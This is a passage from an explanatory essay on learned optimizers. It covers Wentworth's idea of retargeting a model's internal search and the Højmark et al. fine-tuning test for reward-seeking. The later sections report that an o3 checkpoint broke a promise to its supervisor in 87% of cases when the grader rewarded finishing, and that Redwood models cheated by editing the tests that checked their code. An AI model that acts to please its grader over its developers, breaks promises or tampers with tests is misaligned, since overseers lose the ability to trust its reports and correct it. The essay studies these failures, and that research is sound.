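- *power to act*, meaning that outputs have effects without a person deciding to carry them out.

The lookup table below lists a plan for every problem in some class, and the chess engine uses an ordinary tree search.

| System | Explicit objective | Model of the world | Generality | Evaluates alternatives | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
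| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No, though its equations may describe something real | All linear systems with a unique solution | No | No |
| Lookup table | No | No | As broad as its entries | No | No |
| Thermostat | A target temperature | No | No | No | Yes, over the heating |
| A* | Yes, a goal and path costs | Yes, the map it receives | Any problem stated as states, actions and costs | Yes, partial routes | No |
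| Chess engine | Yes, a score for positions | Only of the game | No | Yes | Only over its own moves |
| Human planner | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

Some entries are debatable. People can usually state the goal of an errand, but the brain probably doesn't store one criterion that governs everything a person does. If an explicit objective had to be a single stored function, people might not count as optimizers under the 2019 definition, even though the paper uses them as its main example.

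A* and the chess engine fit the 2019 definition best, but neither is dangerous. The route A* returns has no effect until someone drives it. The human planner is the only example that has a broad model of the world, generality and the power to act, and those three properties account for most of the harm people can do to each other.

Two of the five properties have substitutes. A system can have a consistent aim without an explicit objective, as the lander does, and it can find good actions without evaluating alternatives, as elimination does when it moves the cart. It is harder to think of a substitute for a model of the world in a system that has to succeed in unfamiliar situations. Learned reactions might work for a long time, but only where new situations resemble old ones.

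Unlike the other properties, power to act isn't a feature of the solver's algorithm. Developers can connect A* to a self-driving car without changing the algorithm. People can also give a system power by following its advice. A language model that takes a goal from its user, knows a great deal about the world and has access to a computer is already much closer to the bottom row than to any other, whether or not it compares plans before it acts.

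### Redirecting a search to a chosen goal

The choice of definition has practical consequences for a safety technique that Wentworth proposed shortly before writing the essay on general-purpose search. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, supposes that researchers have very good tools for understanding networks and suggests using them as follows:

1. Find the model's internal concept for the goal that developers want it to have, such as doing what the user intends.
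2. Find the model's internal search process.
3. Set the search process's goal input to that concept.

This would eliminate the *inner alignment problem*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for the difficulty of making a learned objective match the training objective. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

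The plan needs a solver whose goal input is separate from the rest of its machinery, but the solver doesn't have to compare candidates. Elimination would be easy to redirect, because the goal for the cart is in the right-hand sides of the equations. Leela's policy network shows signs of comparing continuations, but nobody knows of an input that would make it play for anything except a win.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that the systems people worry about would have such an input. He pointed out that a model with a budget of 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans and pick the best. It might consider ten, or a million, but then most of the work of finding a good plan is in generating the candidates. Picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits of information. Comparing a million plans supplies about 20 bits, so the process that generated the million must have supplied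 the other 312. If that process suits the old goal, changing only the final comparison would select the best of a million plans that are irrelevant to the new goal.

Wentworth replied that good heuristics mostly depend on the environment, or that the search can generate them when it receives a goal. Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole model is a search with a single fixed goal. Training would favor filling such a model with shortcuts for that goal, which would make the model hard to redirect. In the other, which Wentworth had in mind, the model calls a search subroutine with a different subgoal each time.

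Shah had not thought of the second design as a learned optimizer, and asked what its objective would be. The search subroutine accepts any goal, so it has no objective of its own. Another part of the model sets the goal, and that part could be misaligned even if the subroutine works perfectly, so a risk argument that covers only the search is incomplete.

Wentworth replied that he would redirect only the *outermost call*, the one that starts all the others. In the earlier example, a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by way of Sacramento, replacing Seattle with Denver redirects the whole trip, while replacing Sacramento with Denver only adds a detour on the way to Seattle. Shah accepted this as a plausible design but expected real systems to rely more on training for particular domains and less on search.

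Another commenter made a similar objection about the chess engine Stockfish. Its tree search could pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible, but its methods for judging positions would no longer help. Someone would probably also have to recompute its entire endgame table. The commenter expected redirected systems to lose out to specialized ones. Someone replied that a redirected system might be inefficient but still good enough, if developers could redirect all the relevant systems.

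Finding the right concept could be as hard as finding the search. *The pointer resolution problem* warns that even if a model has concepts for the things people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy. A powerful search aimed at a fuzzy concept would have an explicit objective that is slightly wrong, which is the situation the technique is meant to prevent.

Wentworth suggested that if models turn out to have no search that developers can redirect, they may at least not be very dangerous. This assumes that dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which nobody has shown.

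### Testing for a goal by changing beliefs

Behavioral tests can be run even if a solver has no separate goal input and no one has found a search process in it. To learn whether the maze agent pursues doors or red objects, a tester can build a maze with blue doors and watch where the agent goes. It is hard to think of the right maze, especially if the model may detect that it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues developed a test of this kind for *reward-seeking*, which they define as the extent to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs, for instance in training) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that tries to get a high score and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The test therefore makes a model believe that the grader rewards something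 different from what the developers want.

Stating the disagreement in a prompt doesn't work well, because a model may disbelieve it or treat it as a trap. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. For example, the documents might describe a grader that rewards double quotes in code and company leaders who prefer single quotes. They describe only what the grader rewards and what the leaders prefer, never how an AI model responds, so the model can't simply copy a response.

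A second copy of the model learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotes, the test measures

Δ = logit R(grader wants double, leaders want single) − logit R(grader wants single, leaders want double),

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using two opposed preferences is important. A model that learned only that the grader likes double quotes might infer that users like them too, and use them to help the users.

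To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the user and one the company's leaders. The test mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, except that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

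The result mentioned earlier, that later versions of a model sided more with the grader, comes from four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that developed its capabilities without safety training. The increase is an average over 14 sets of coding tasks, and was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The model's behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

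The most worrying result concerned honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its work only by using it. These are the rates at which two checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
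| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was fairly honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it might have passed an ordinary honesty test if it had believed the same about that test.

The test also gave sensible results on two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, rather than by Højmark and colleagues. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, these models had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. On one coding style, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

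None of this shows whether the models search. A network that predicts the reward for several actions and picks the highest would side with the grader, and so would one that had learned a rule to do whatever graders like. The test requires a model of the world that includes graders, so it would be meaningless for elimination or a thermostat. It also differs from redirecting a search, because when the late checkpoint starts keeping its promises, its beliefs about the grader have changed, but it may be trying to please the grader just as much as before.

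Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results. They warn that a negative result in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The same uncertainty applies to vigji's failure to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3.
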